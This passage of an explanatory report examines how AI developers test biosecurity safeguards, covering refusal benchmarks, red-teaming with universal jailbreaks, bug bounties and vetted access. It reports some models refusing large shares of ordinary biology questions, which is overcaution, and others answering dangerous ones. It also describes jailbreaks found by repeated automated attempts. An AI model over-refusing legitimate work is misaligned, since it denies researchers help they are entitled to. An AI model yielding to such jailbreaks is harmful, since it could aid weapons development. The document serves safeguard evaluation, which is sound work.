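One solution is to run smaller trials more often, using the same tasks and scoring each time so the results can be combined. The Oxford team plans to repeat its study over time and in other countries and languages. Small trials need to measure outcomes that are neither very rare nor nearly universal, such as growing cells successfully, because a trial with 30 people would provide almost no information about an outcome that 6% of them achieve. Progress through intermediate steps is more informative for the same reason. Tasks on a computer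 are cheaper to repeat than laboratory work, but a developer who tested only those would miss the stage at which the novices in Boston got stuck.

A developer can also rely on an older trial if it explains why the result still applies. If an older model gave novices substantial uplift, a more capable successor probably does too, unless its safeguards prevent it. A finding of no uplift is harder to carry over, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Wrong DNA sequences held back their AI group, but by early 2026 models were beating the median expert at designing DNA fragments. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A 2026 safety report that cited the 5.2% as reassurance would have to explain why neither of these advances matters.

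The developer of a health assistant should identify what went wrong in the older trial and show that it has changed. If users left out important symptoms, the developer could show that the new model asks for them and that users answer. This would take a few dozen users and a few weeks, and would be much more convincing than a higher exam score.

### Citing a trial and checking the citation

A safety report that cites a trial should name every model version, the dates on which participants could use it, and the safeguards in place. In the Boston laboratory, participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two of the eight weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last week, so the trial provides little evidence about either model. The report should also describe who took part, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and how many dropped out. A trial with biology students may not predict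 what people with no scientific education would do.

A safety report should give the result for the primary endpoint first, with the number of people in each group and the confidence interval, even if another result is more flattering. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the second Penda trial, titled its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The title is accurate, but there was no significant difference in the primary endpoint, as is reported further down in the announcement.

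Registration lets an outsider check whether the endpoint changed by looking up the registry number and comparing the registered plan and its date with the published paper. Changes are common and often reasonable. After their trial had ended, but before they knew who was in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus, and they explain why. Bean and colleagues registered their comparison between groups of people but added the tests of models alone later, so the well-known contrast between 94.9% and 34.5% rests partly on an unregistered experiment. That gap is still far too large to come from selective analysis.

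The report should also state who funded the trial and what other roles the funders had in it. OpenAI funded the first Penda study, took part in the analysis, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies whose models were tested, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants online, supported the Oxford trial and supplied its participants. These ties do not make the results wrong, and two of the three trials produced findings that their funders were unlikely to want to advertise.

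Readers can do some checks with only a calculator. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. The difference is probably a typing error and doesn't affect the conclusions, but a developer that repeats the larger figure has evidently not checked it. Readers should also look for corrections on the journal's website. The Oxford paper has one, *Publisher Correction*, which fixes only the labels on a chart's axis. Hong and colleagues have published their analysis code, so a statistician can rerun the calculation behind the 1.42.

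## Tests of which biology requests a model refuses

The novices in the Boston laboratory used models with no safety classifiers running, but the public usually gets a model that refuses some requests. Developers often report what percentage of dangerous requests the model refuses. That figure is misleading on its own, because a model that refused every question, including how vaccines work, would score 100%. Testers therefore need to use one set of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer, and report the errors on both.

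Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) write in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models. Three groups published refusal tests for biology in 2026, and their results for the same model were sometimes very different.

### How BioTIER works

SecureBio's refusal test covers the most models. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The prompts fall into three tiers:

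| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow set of topics with the highest risk, such as evading the checks on DNA orders | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

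The refusal score covers the 398 prompts in the top two tiers, and the answer score covers the other 144. This division suits a public chatbot, but a product restricted to vetted scientists should answer the middle-tier prompts. A model that refused all 249 top-tier prompts and answered all 149 middle-tier ones would follow SecureBio's recommendations for verified researchers, but its refusal score would be only 62.6%.

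The experts varied the length, tone and directness of the prompts so that a filter couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming words. They also made the benign tier fairly difficult. Ten of its 24 themes are close to the boundary, including the history of biological weapons programmes and the rules for containing pathogens in laboratories.

Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to each model ten times, as a single message without tools. They recorded a refusal if the developer's filter blocked the request. Otherwise, three small models from different companies (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) voted on whether the response contained the specific information requested. A response that gave the information with warnings counted as an answer, and one that gave only general background counted as a refusal. If the response was empty, the graders read the model's reasoning,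 where it was available.

The three graders agreed on about 96% of the responses they marked. They did not check accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer to a dangerous question counted as a failure to refuse. The refusal score measures how often a model gives the kind of information requested, but not how much that information would help anyone.

### Results for 52 models

Marshall and colleagues tested the models between April and June 2026. The models refused from 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous prompts. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the benign prompts, the lowest share of any model, while most models answered more than 98%.

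SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes over-refusal mainly to misjudgements close to the boundary, but its detailed results only partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 of the benign prompts in at least seven of ten runs. Of these, 23 were among the 60 prompts close to the boundary, and the other ten were among the 84 on ordinary subjects such as protein engineering, so it refused about 12% of the ordinary prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused one of the six prompts about viral symptoms, vaccines and treatments, which patients also ask about.

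As with missed emergencies, a high average can hide poor results on one subject. On one theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons, Sonnet 4.6 failed to refuse six of the 12 dangerous prompts, and most models refused none. Those six made up 43% of all the dangerous prompts that Sonnet 4.6 failed to refuse.

No open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous prompts; OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398, and adding the answers of other permissive models raised the total only to 388. One company's refusal score shows how hard it is to get dangerous information from that company's product, not from AI in general, since a person refused by one model can try another.

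### Combining the two errors

Youden's J is a simple way to combine the two scores, and statisticians also use it for diagnostic tests:

J = share of dangerous requests refused + share of benign requests answered − 1

A model that refuses everything gets a J of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that answers everything. A perfect model gets 1. A negative J means that the model refuses benign requests more often than dangerous ones. Marshall and colleagues do not report J, but it can be calculated from their scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, J is 0.964 + 0.763 − 1 = 0.727.

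Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the dangerous prompts in May and answered between 95.3% and 97.8% of the benign ones. Its J was therefore between 0.755 and 0.780, higher than Sonnet 4.6's. But it failed to refuse 19.8% of the dangerous prompts, more than five times Sonnet 4.6's 3.6%. J weights the two error rates equally, so Grok's better record on benign prompts outweighed its worse record on dangerous ones.

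Whether that is reasonable depends on how common dangerous requests are and how much harm an answer could do. Suppose a million people each ask a biology question, and 100 of them ask a dangerous one. At the BioTIER rates, Grok 4.20 would answer about 16 more dangerous questions than Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet 4.6 would refuse roughly 190,000 to 215,000 more benign ones. Sonnet 4.6 would be the better choice only if answering one dangerous question did more harm than wrongly refusing about 12,000 benign ones. That is plausible for help with a pandemic virus but not for a routine laboratory method. The real number of wrongful refusals would be much lower, because few people ask questions as close to the boundary as BioTIER's.

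J also gives every dangerous prompt the same weight, whether it concerns a catastrophic weapon or a research method that a verified scientist may use. Developers can publish J as a summary, but readers need both rates used to calculate it, preferably for each tier.

### Matched prompts and partial answers

In BioTIER, the dangerous and benign prompts differ in subject, length and detail, so it is hard to tell what makes a model refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 141 prompts, made from 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The versions of a task have the same steps and differ only in the target protein. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from a serious pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms in the dual-use version. All five researchers work for the company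 Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their main concern is that refusals stop legitimate research.

They ran each prompt five times on 19 models in May 2026. A panel of AI judges sorted the responses into five levels: a full answer, a partial answer with explicit hedging, an indirect refusal that changes the subject or narrows the task, a direct refusal, and an unusable response. The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any model should refuse, and calculated J separately with these in place of the dual-use prompts. The results for six of the models were:

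| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J (dual-use) | Openly harmful refused | J (openly harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 10.7% | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% | 0.922 |
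| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% | 0.085 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but its J is close to zero because it refused almost everything, including benign prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6. Both refused all the dual-use prompts, so they would have looked equally good in a report that gave only the dual-use refusal rate.

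Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly on one J and very well on the other, and which score matters more depends on what a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts are written as legitimate research. Designing a protein that binds to a toxin, for example, is also a way to develop an antidote. A developer could reasonably decide that its model should help with such requests and refuse only openly harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues prefer the J based on dual-use prompts because telling matched tasks apart is harder, but a high score on it shows that a model's refusals agree with their tiers, which doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

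Oddly, GPT-5.4 Mini seems to refuse ambiguous requests more often than openly harmful ones. The grading may partly explain this. For the 15 openly harmful prompts, the researchers replaced the AI judges with a program that looked for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of each response. In a check on 150 responses, the program agreed with the judges 97.3% of the time, and every disagreement was a hedged refusal that the program had missed. GPT-5.4 Mini gave more indirect refusals to the dual-use prompts than any other model, so the program may have missed more of its refusals.

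The five levels also distinguish partial answers, which a simple split between refusals and answers would miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 16.2% of the dual-use prompts fully and 64.3% partially, with hedging. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial answers to at least 10%. A warning followed by most of the procedure may help a user nearly as much as a full answer. The judges found a safety-related reason for the hedging in only 32.4% of the 540 partial answers from these nine models.

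The definition of a refusal can change the result. In their methods section, Weidener and colleagues define their headline refusal rate as direct refusals plus unusable responses, but in their results they use direct plus indirect refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dual-use requests is 17.0% under the definition used in the results and would be 9.0% under the one in the methods.

BioTIER and RefusalBench disagree most about Kimi K2.6. On BioTIER, it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and answered at least about 98% of the benign ones. On RefusalBench, it refused 91.5% of tasks involving ordinary human proteins. The difference in prompts probably can't explain the gap. The two research teams may have used the model through different services, with different filters or instructions.

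A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. Weidener and colleagues gave every model the same short system prompt, telling it to act as a computational biology assistant and answer as completely as possible. On a subset of 36 prompts, they tried four other wordings of this system prompt with five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by no more than 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. If a developer publishes a refusal rate without the system prompt, customers could therefore see a very different rate.

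### Hazards hidden in agent tasks

BioTIER and RefusalBench both put the danger in the text of the request. Someone using an AI agent can instead attach a file that contains the danger and not mention it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 46 "Red-Team" tasks that look like normal research but conceal a hazard in the data. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence shows that it is a toxin. The test also has 61 "Routine" tasks based on published research, many of which contain words that might trigger a filter.

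The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model read files and run tools. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the tasks with hidden hazards and from 7% to 74% on the routine ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which would give it a negative J.

This result is partly due to the test's design. The researchers chose routine tasks that often mention pathogens or toxins, and kept obvious warning words out of the dangerous ones. They also don't claim that an ideal model would answer every routine task. The test still shows that filters that react to wording can block legitimate work and miss hazards in a file. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, as one would expect if the filters were reacting to general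 biology vocabulary.

Most refusals came from the developers' filters, before the model had examined the files. With GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. When simply asked to do the work, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 13% of the hidden hazards. They correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% when the researchers told them that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them to accept or refuse it. The improvement is small, and the filters blocked so many runs that few were left to measure.

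LatchBio, the company whose platform ran the test, later reported much better results for an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6. The model refused more than half of the hidden hazards and answered more than half of the routine tasks in every harness, and nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself. In one case, it detected that someone had deliberately mislabelled a virus. This suggests that a model can detect some hazards by examining the data. But LatchBio does not give the exact rates, and scoring above 50% on both sets guarantees only that J is above zero. The company also ranks the models by a weighted sum of the two scores without stating the weights.

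### Changes after release

A developer can adjust its filters at any time without releasing a new model. Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER again on 2 July 2026 for four models they had tested in May, using the same prompts and grading:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
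| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

The models' answer rates on benign prompts changed by only about two points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro became much safer by this measure with almost no increase in over-refusal. All of its refusals came from the model itself in May, but nearly all came from a filter in July, so Google had probably added or tightened one. SecureBio's July announcement lists GPT-5.5 Pro among the models whose refusals fell, but the paper lists no second run for that model, so SecureBio probably meant GPT-5.5.

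These changes are large enough to reorder a ranking. Grok 4.20's J in May was higher than the 0.727 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored in April, but by July it had fallen to between about 0.61 and 0.68. Marshall and colleagues did not retest Sonnet 4.6, so its score may have changed too. The ranking of all 52 models has the same problem, because the earliest and latest tests were 11 weeks apart.

Since October, SecureBio has run BioTIER regularly and published the results on its dashboard. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of benign prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, or about 28 more of the 144 prompts. It still refused about 99% of the dangerous ones. These rates give a rise in J from about 0.36 to 0.56. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in its card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that it had continued to reduce false alarms from its classifiers.

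Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of dangerous prompts in early October but only about 80% a month later, and it answered slightly more benign prompts. SecureBio traced both changes to the number of requests that the companies' filters blocked. Most of the other models it tracks have been steady so far.

A system card describes safeguards as they were at or just before launch. Within weeks, someone relying on the card for Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7 could have overestimated or underestimated what the model refused. Developers could fix this by adding a dated note to the card whenever they significantly change a filter, with new scores for both harmful and legitimate prompts.

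### When a model never fails

Some developers may report that a model refused every dangerous request in a test. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of requests. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, which is about 3/*n*. This rule gives the limit of about 3% for the 98 chatbot conversations that physicians never had to stop. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, more than seven times the number of dangerous prompts in BioTIER.

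Seven of the models in RefusalBench refused the openly harmful prompts in all 75 attempts. By this rule, their failure rate on such prompts is probably below 4%. But the attempts were 15 prompts repeated five times each, and repeats add much less information than new prompts would. Counting only the 15 different prompts raises the limit to about 20%. The most defensible limit is between the two, so a report that gave only "75 out of 75" would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

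The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. BioTIER doesn't cover languages other than English, conversations with several messages, or deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. An attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works, so the failure rate on a fixed list of prompts is a poor guide to the attacker's chance of success.

### What to disclose and how to repeat the test

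The report should state who wrote the prompts, how many were in each tier, and how the writers assigned prompts to tiers. It should also name the grader and explain how the grader treated partial answers, indirect refusals and empty responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 17.0% and 9.0% show how much these rules can matter.

Testers should also report the exact configuration: the model version, the filters, the system prompt, the tools and the service they used to reach the model. They should list refusals by the model separately from blocks by a filter, because a developer can change a filter quickly and some customers may get the model without it. If a blocked question goes to another model, as with Claude Fable 5, they should state whether they counted the other model's answer.

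A report should give both error rates together, with the date of the test and the number of prompts and runs. A breakdown by theme would reveal gaps like the one in BioTIER, and the developer can replace a sensitive theme's name with a code, as SecureBio did. Little of this is dangerous to publish. In its principles for assessing models, SecureBio commits to disclosing its tests, settings, results and period of access, while withholding hazardous material such as anything covered by BioTIER's refusal set.

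RefusalBench is the easiest of the three tests to repeat. Weidener and colleagues have published the 141 main prompts, the system prompt and their code, and running the main prompts five times takes 705 requests per model. They keep the 15 openly harmful prompts private but have published a digital fingerprint of each, so a researcher who gets the text through approved channels can check that it is unaltered. Because the main prompts are public, later models might be trained on them, which could inflate their scores.

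SecureBio gives BioTIER to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers on request, and has held back some prompts to detect models trained on the test. Readers without access to the private prompts can use SecureBio's dashboard, matching the date as well as the model version. Wintermute and colleagues have published only two of the 107 tasks in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, but the paper directs readers to a website where they can explore the results and the agents' recorded steps.

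Over-refusal is much easier for an outsider to check, because the test requires no dangerous material. A university department could collect 150 questions from its own students and staff, ask a model each one several times, and repeat the test every month. To test refusals of dangerous requests, an outsider would first have to write some, which is itself a risk, and might lose their account for sending them.

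## Red-teaming of biological safeguards

Red-teamers study each refusal, change their approach, and continue until they either find one failure they can reproduce or run out of time, whereas a refusal test uses a fixed list of prompts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an example from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An AI system at first declined to explain how to make a lethal mixture, so a test that asked only once would have recorded a refusal, but after thousands of automated attempts the system provided a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

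Even a high average refusal rate can hide this danger. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of severe biological attack prompts with the production filters switched off. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, each with a 98.2% chance of refusal, Astra would refuse all of them only about 16% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker's failures tend to resemble each other, so the true figure could be quite different. OpenAI also uses automated attackers that adapt over several messages, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts.

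The expert red-teaming in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card was meant to find out how much the model could help without safeguards, whereas red-teaming of safeguards tests whether someone can get that help with the safeguards on.

### Threat model, testers and access

The developer first decides which attackers it is worried about and what they would need. OpenAI wrote three scenarios for its High level, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It keeps the scenarios private but has shown them to selected outside experts. It assumes that a novice would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about a single dangerous answer than about a method that keeps working. Its testers therefore look mainly for a "universal jailbreak", which gets past the safeguards on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. The assumption is reasonable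 for a novice, but a trained biologist might need only one answer.

The testers need expertise in both security and biology. A security specialist may get past a filter without being able to tell whether the answer is correct, while a biologist can judge the answer but may not know how to get it. AISI combined both when it tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 between May and August 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute received:

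- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- model variants with some safeguards removed
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations
- the option to switch off individual protections, so that testers could attack the others separately

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Testers with this much access find weaknesses faster, and the developer learns which layer failed. But some of the failures they find would be much harder for an ordinary user to discover. A report should state what access the testers had as well as how many hours they spent, since ten hours of testing with the monitor's reasoning visible may reveal more than a hundred without it.

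### Grading, repair and retesting

A jailbreak can get a model to give prohibited answers and still be of little use if it also makes the model less capable. In the Astra exercise, OpenAI first assessed how much prohibited content a jailbreak unlocked and then how much ability the model lost. For cybersecurity, testers could measure that loss by checking whether the model still produced working attacks on software. OpenAI does not describe an equivalent check for biology, where nobody can safely try out the model's answers. Expert judgement is the obvious substitute, and the safety report should explain how the experts reached their conclusions.

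Testers should also record minor findings, because an attacker may be able to combine them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and at first thought neither was usable. It then combined them with another kind of attack and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This work concerned computer security, so a developer should not cite it as evidence about biological safeguards.

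After a developer fixes a vulnerability, the same testers should attack the new version, since the fix may stop only the exact attack they reported. AISI and OpenAI worked this way, meeting roughly every week. Developers should also save old attacks and run them against each new model. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that jailbreak resistance had worsened in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. He describes the problem as only partly mitigated. Two months earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as far more robust than its predecessors.

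### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

The fullest public account of red-teaming biological safeguards is still from 2025. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems. OpenAI changed the product, fixed its policy enforcement, and retrained parts of its classifiers. Some of the weaknesses were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out unchecked, so testing the model alone would have missed them.

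OpenAI reports that its other stress-testing of biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, but the announcement does not give separate figures for staff and outsiders, or for biologists and security specialists.

By the end of the 2025 exercise, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. OpenAI argues that its monitoring would probably flag and ban a real attacker during this process. This argument is fair for someone developing an attack from scratch on one account, but weaker for someone who copies a finished attack, because most of the warnings came during development.

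Anthropic's safeguards went through similar testing. CyberScoop reports that the company gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers and to Claude models at several stages of development. Whittaker's law firm summary, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes how AISI and CAISI attacked successive versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which led Anthropic to change the classifiers' design.

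For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming firms. The firms could see which safeguard layer had blocked a request. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. It does not name the firms or say how many hours they worked, so this finding is much harder to interpret than the 2025 one.

OpenAI reports that part of its automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or just over eight days on a thousand such chips. The figure covers only the computing used by the model under attack, and OpenAI does not say how much of it went to biology. It also can't be converted into hours of expert work, because a program may make thousands of nearly identical attempts.

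OpenAI's internal searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with software attacks, and the company says it took measures against them. The internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which may be why they found weaknesses and the four firms did not. The weaknesses may also have been too minor to meet the criteria set for the firms. OpenAI does not say whether its searches found any new biological jailbreaks.

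### Bounty programmes

A developer can also invite many people to look for failures in its safeguards and offer a prize for finding one. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt, called a universal jailbreak, that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set the same task for GPT-5, with $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and kept the top prize at $25,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize and made the bounty a continuing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models.

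The rules are stricter than the conditions a real attacker faces. To win the top prize for GPT-5.5, a participant had to get all five answers with a single prompt in a new chat, without triggering moderation. An attacker could settle for three useful answers, obtained with different prompts after several warnings. An unclaimed prize would therefore not mean that the safeguards would stop every attack that matters. The July announcement does not say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

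The size of the prize also limits how much effort a bounty attracts. Someone who thinks they have a 5% chance of winning $50,000 would win $2,500 on average, which pays for 50 hours at $50 an hour. Some participants work for reputation or interest, but a developer shouldn't assume that a large prize produced thousands of hours of testing. The developer should publish the number of active participants and an estimate of the hours they spent.

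### What "no serious failure found" means

Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and a given group of testers would need *m* hours on average to find it. If they are equally likely to find it in any hour, the chance that they find nothing in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*m*). The table gives this chance for two amounts of effort:

| Average time needed to find the jailbreak | Chance of finding nothing in 50 hours | Chance of finding nothing in 5,000 hours |
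|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | About 1 in 4,000 | Practically zero |
| 100 hours | 61% | Practically zero |
| 2,000 hours | 98% | 8% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.5% | 61% |

The Star reports that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026, which is a realistic figure for an easy case. Fifty hours of equally skilled work would almost certainly reveal a weakness like that, but would probably miss one that takes 100 hours to find.

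The rule of three from refusal tests also applies here. With 95% confidence, the average discovery time is at least about 17 hours if red-teamers find nothing in 50 hours, and at least about 1,670 hours if they find nothing in 5,000. One person would need about ten months of full-time work to reach 1,670 hours, but a team of 20 would need only about two weeks.

Neither result gives the probability that the safeguards will fail in use, which also depends on how many people attack them and for how long. For example, if the average discovery time is exactly 1,670 hours and each attacker spends ten hours, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds, while about six successes would be expected from a thousand attackers.

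The calculation also assumes that every hour is equally productive, which is rarely true. Testers learn as they go, and they run out of ideas. If 100 people each spend 50 hours trying the same familiar attacks, their 5,000 hours may reveal little more than the first few people found. The estimate applies only to the version tested and to attackers with skill and access similar to the testers'. A new technique or a change to a filter could make it obsolete within a day.

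A series of results from comparable testers is more informative. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This is good evidence that safeguards improved, but AISI still found a way past those of every system it tested, and several hours is not long for a determined attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute mainly evaluates general-purpose language models, so the trend may not hold for tools that design DNA or proteins.

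### When the developer chooses the testers

The developer usually selects the testers, defines what counts as a failure and decides what to publish. A testing firm that hopes for more work has a reason not to embarrass its client. On the other hand, OpenAI says that firms that test several of its launches learn its policies and refine their attacks. Those firms may still keep overlooking the same weaknesses, so a developer should add new testers to each exercise.

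Open bounties are one possible answer, but OpenAI's bounty is not very open. The company selects participants from applications and requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement that covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. There is a good reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, but it doesn't apply to the number of participants or whether anyone won.

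Government testers don't depend on the developer for income, and they publish unfavorable results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in its test. But OpenAI supplied those requests, so the scope of even a government test can depend on the developer. Access is also voluntary, so a developer that expected a poor result could refuse it or grant it too late to fix the problems testers find.

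A government review may also involve no red-teaming. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that Astra went through a voluntary White House review and that officials requested no changes to its safety measures. Readers can't tell from his statement whether officials tried to break the safeguards and failed, or only read OpenAI's documents.

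In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity organisation NTI praises OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT agent and wants such care to become standard practice among developers. A common standard would help most if it included the same attack exercise for every developer, run by testers the developers did not choose. Readers could then compare results, which they can't do when each developer sets its own criteria.

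### What to disclose and what testers can confirm

A report should name the organisations that did the testing, or explain why it can't, and state how many biologists and security specialists took part. It should give the hours these people worked separately from computing time, along with the test dates and the access they had. It should also identify the model version and the safeguards that were on. The report should say whether account bans were active, because they would have made AISI's work in 2025 much harder.

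The developer should report how many findings fell at each level of severity and define the levels plainly. It should also say how many failures it had not repaired at launch, how serious they were, and what it did to limit the risk in the meantime. None of this requires describing an attack. For each repair, the developer should state who retested it, on which version, and whether related attacks still worked. It should also say whether it made further changes after the last retest.

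Outsiders can't repeat the exercise without special access, but they can ask the testers whether the reported hours and dates are correct, whether the developer left out a serious finding, and whether the version tested was the one released to the public. For the 2025 exercise, they could ask AISI whether it agrees with OpenAI's summary of its views. They can't contact Astra's four firms, because those firms are unnamed. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent testers from answering, so developers should include an exception that lets testers confirm these facts and say publicly if they think the report misrepresents their work.

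## Vetted access and open weights

Red-teamers test the safeguards on models that almost anyone can use. For some biology models, the developer relaxes those safeguards but restricts who may use the model, an arrangement OpenAI calls trusted access. Other developers publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. A safety report on a model with vetted access therefore needs evidence about its customers, and a report on an open-weight model needs to cover what happens when some people run it without safeguards.

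### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, with customers such as Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, OpenAI limited access to qualified business customers in the United States. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users.

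OpenAI set these limits voluntarily, as Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хора?* notes in its account of a TIME article. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that nobody lets companies decide how much pollution to put in drinking water. James Diggans, who leads biosecurity policy at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, finds it frustrating that public chatbots refuse questions about, for example, which mutations help COVID spread, but thinks they are right to refuse. Vetted access is meant to spare scientists like him these refusals.

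The programme has grown quickly. By early June, OpenAI had added a route for governments, which its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* presents as a way to support work such as outbreak planning and early warning. In September, it ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, as it announced in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026). In October, it offered approved academic laboratories up to 30 free seats each for up to a year, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). That offer covers only US universities.

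Vetting gets harder as a programme grows. Anyone can confirm that Amgen exists and develops drugs, but a two-year-old company in a country where OpenAI has no staff is much harder to check. If vetting worked during the April preview, that would be only weak evidence that it works now.

### Safeguards on version 5.5

In the June card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI lists four safeguards: checks on applicants, refusals by the model, monitoring for misuse, and security requirements in the contract. It calls trusted access the primary safeguard. OpenAI trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions but refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

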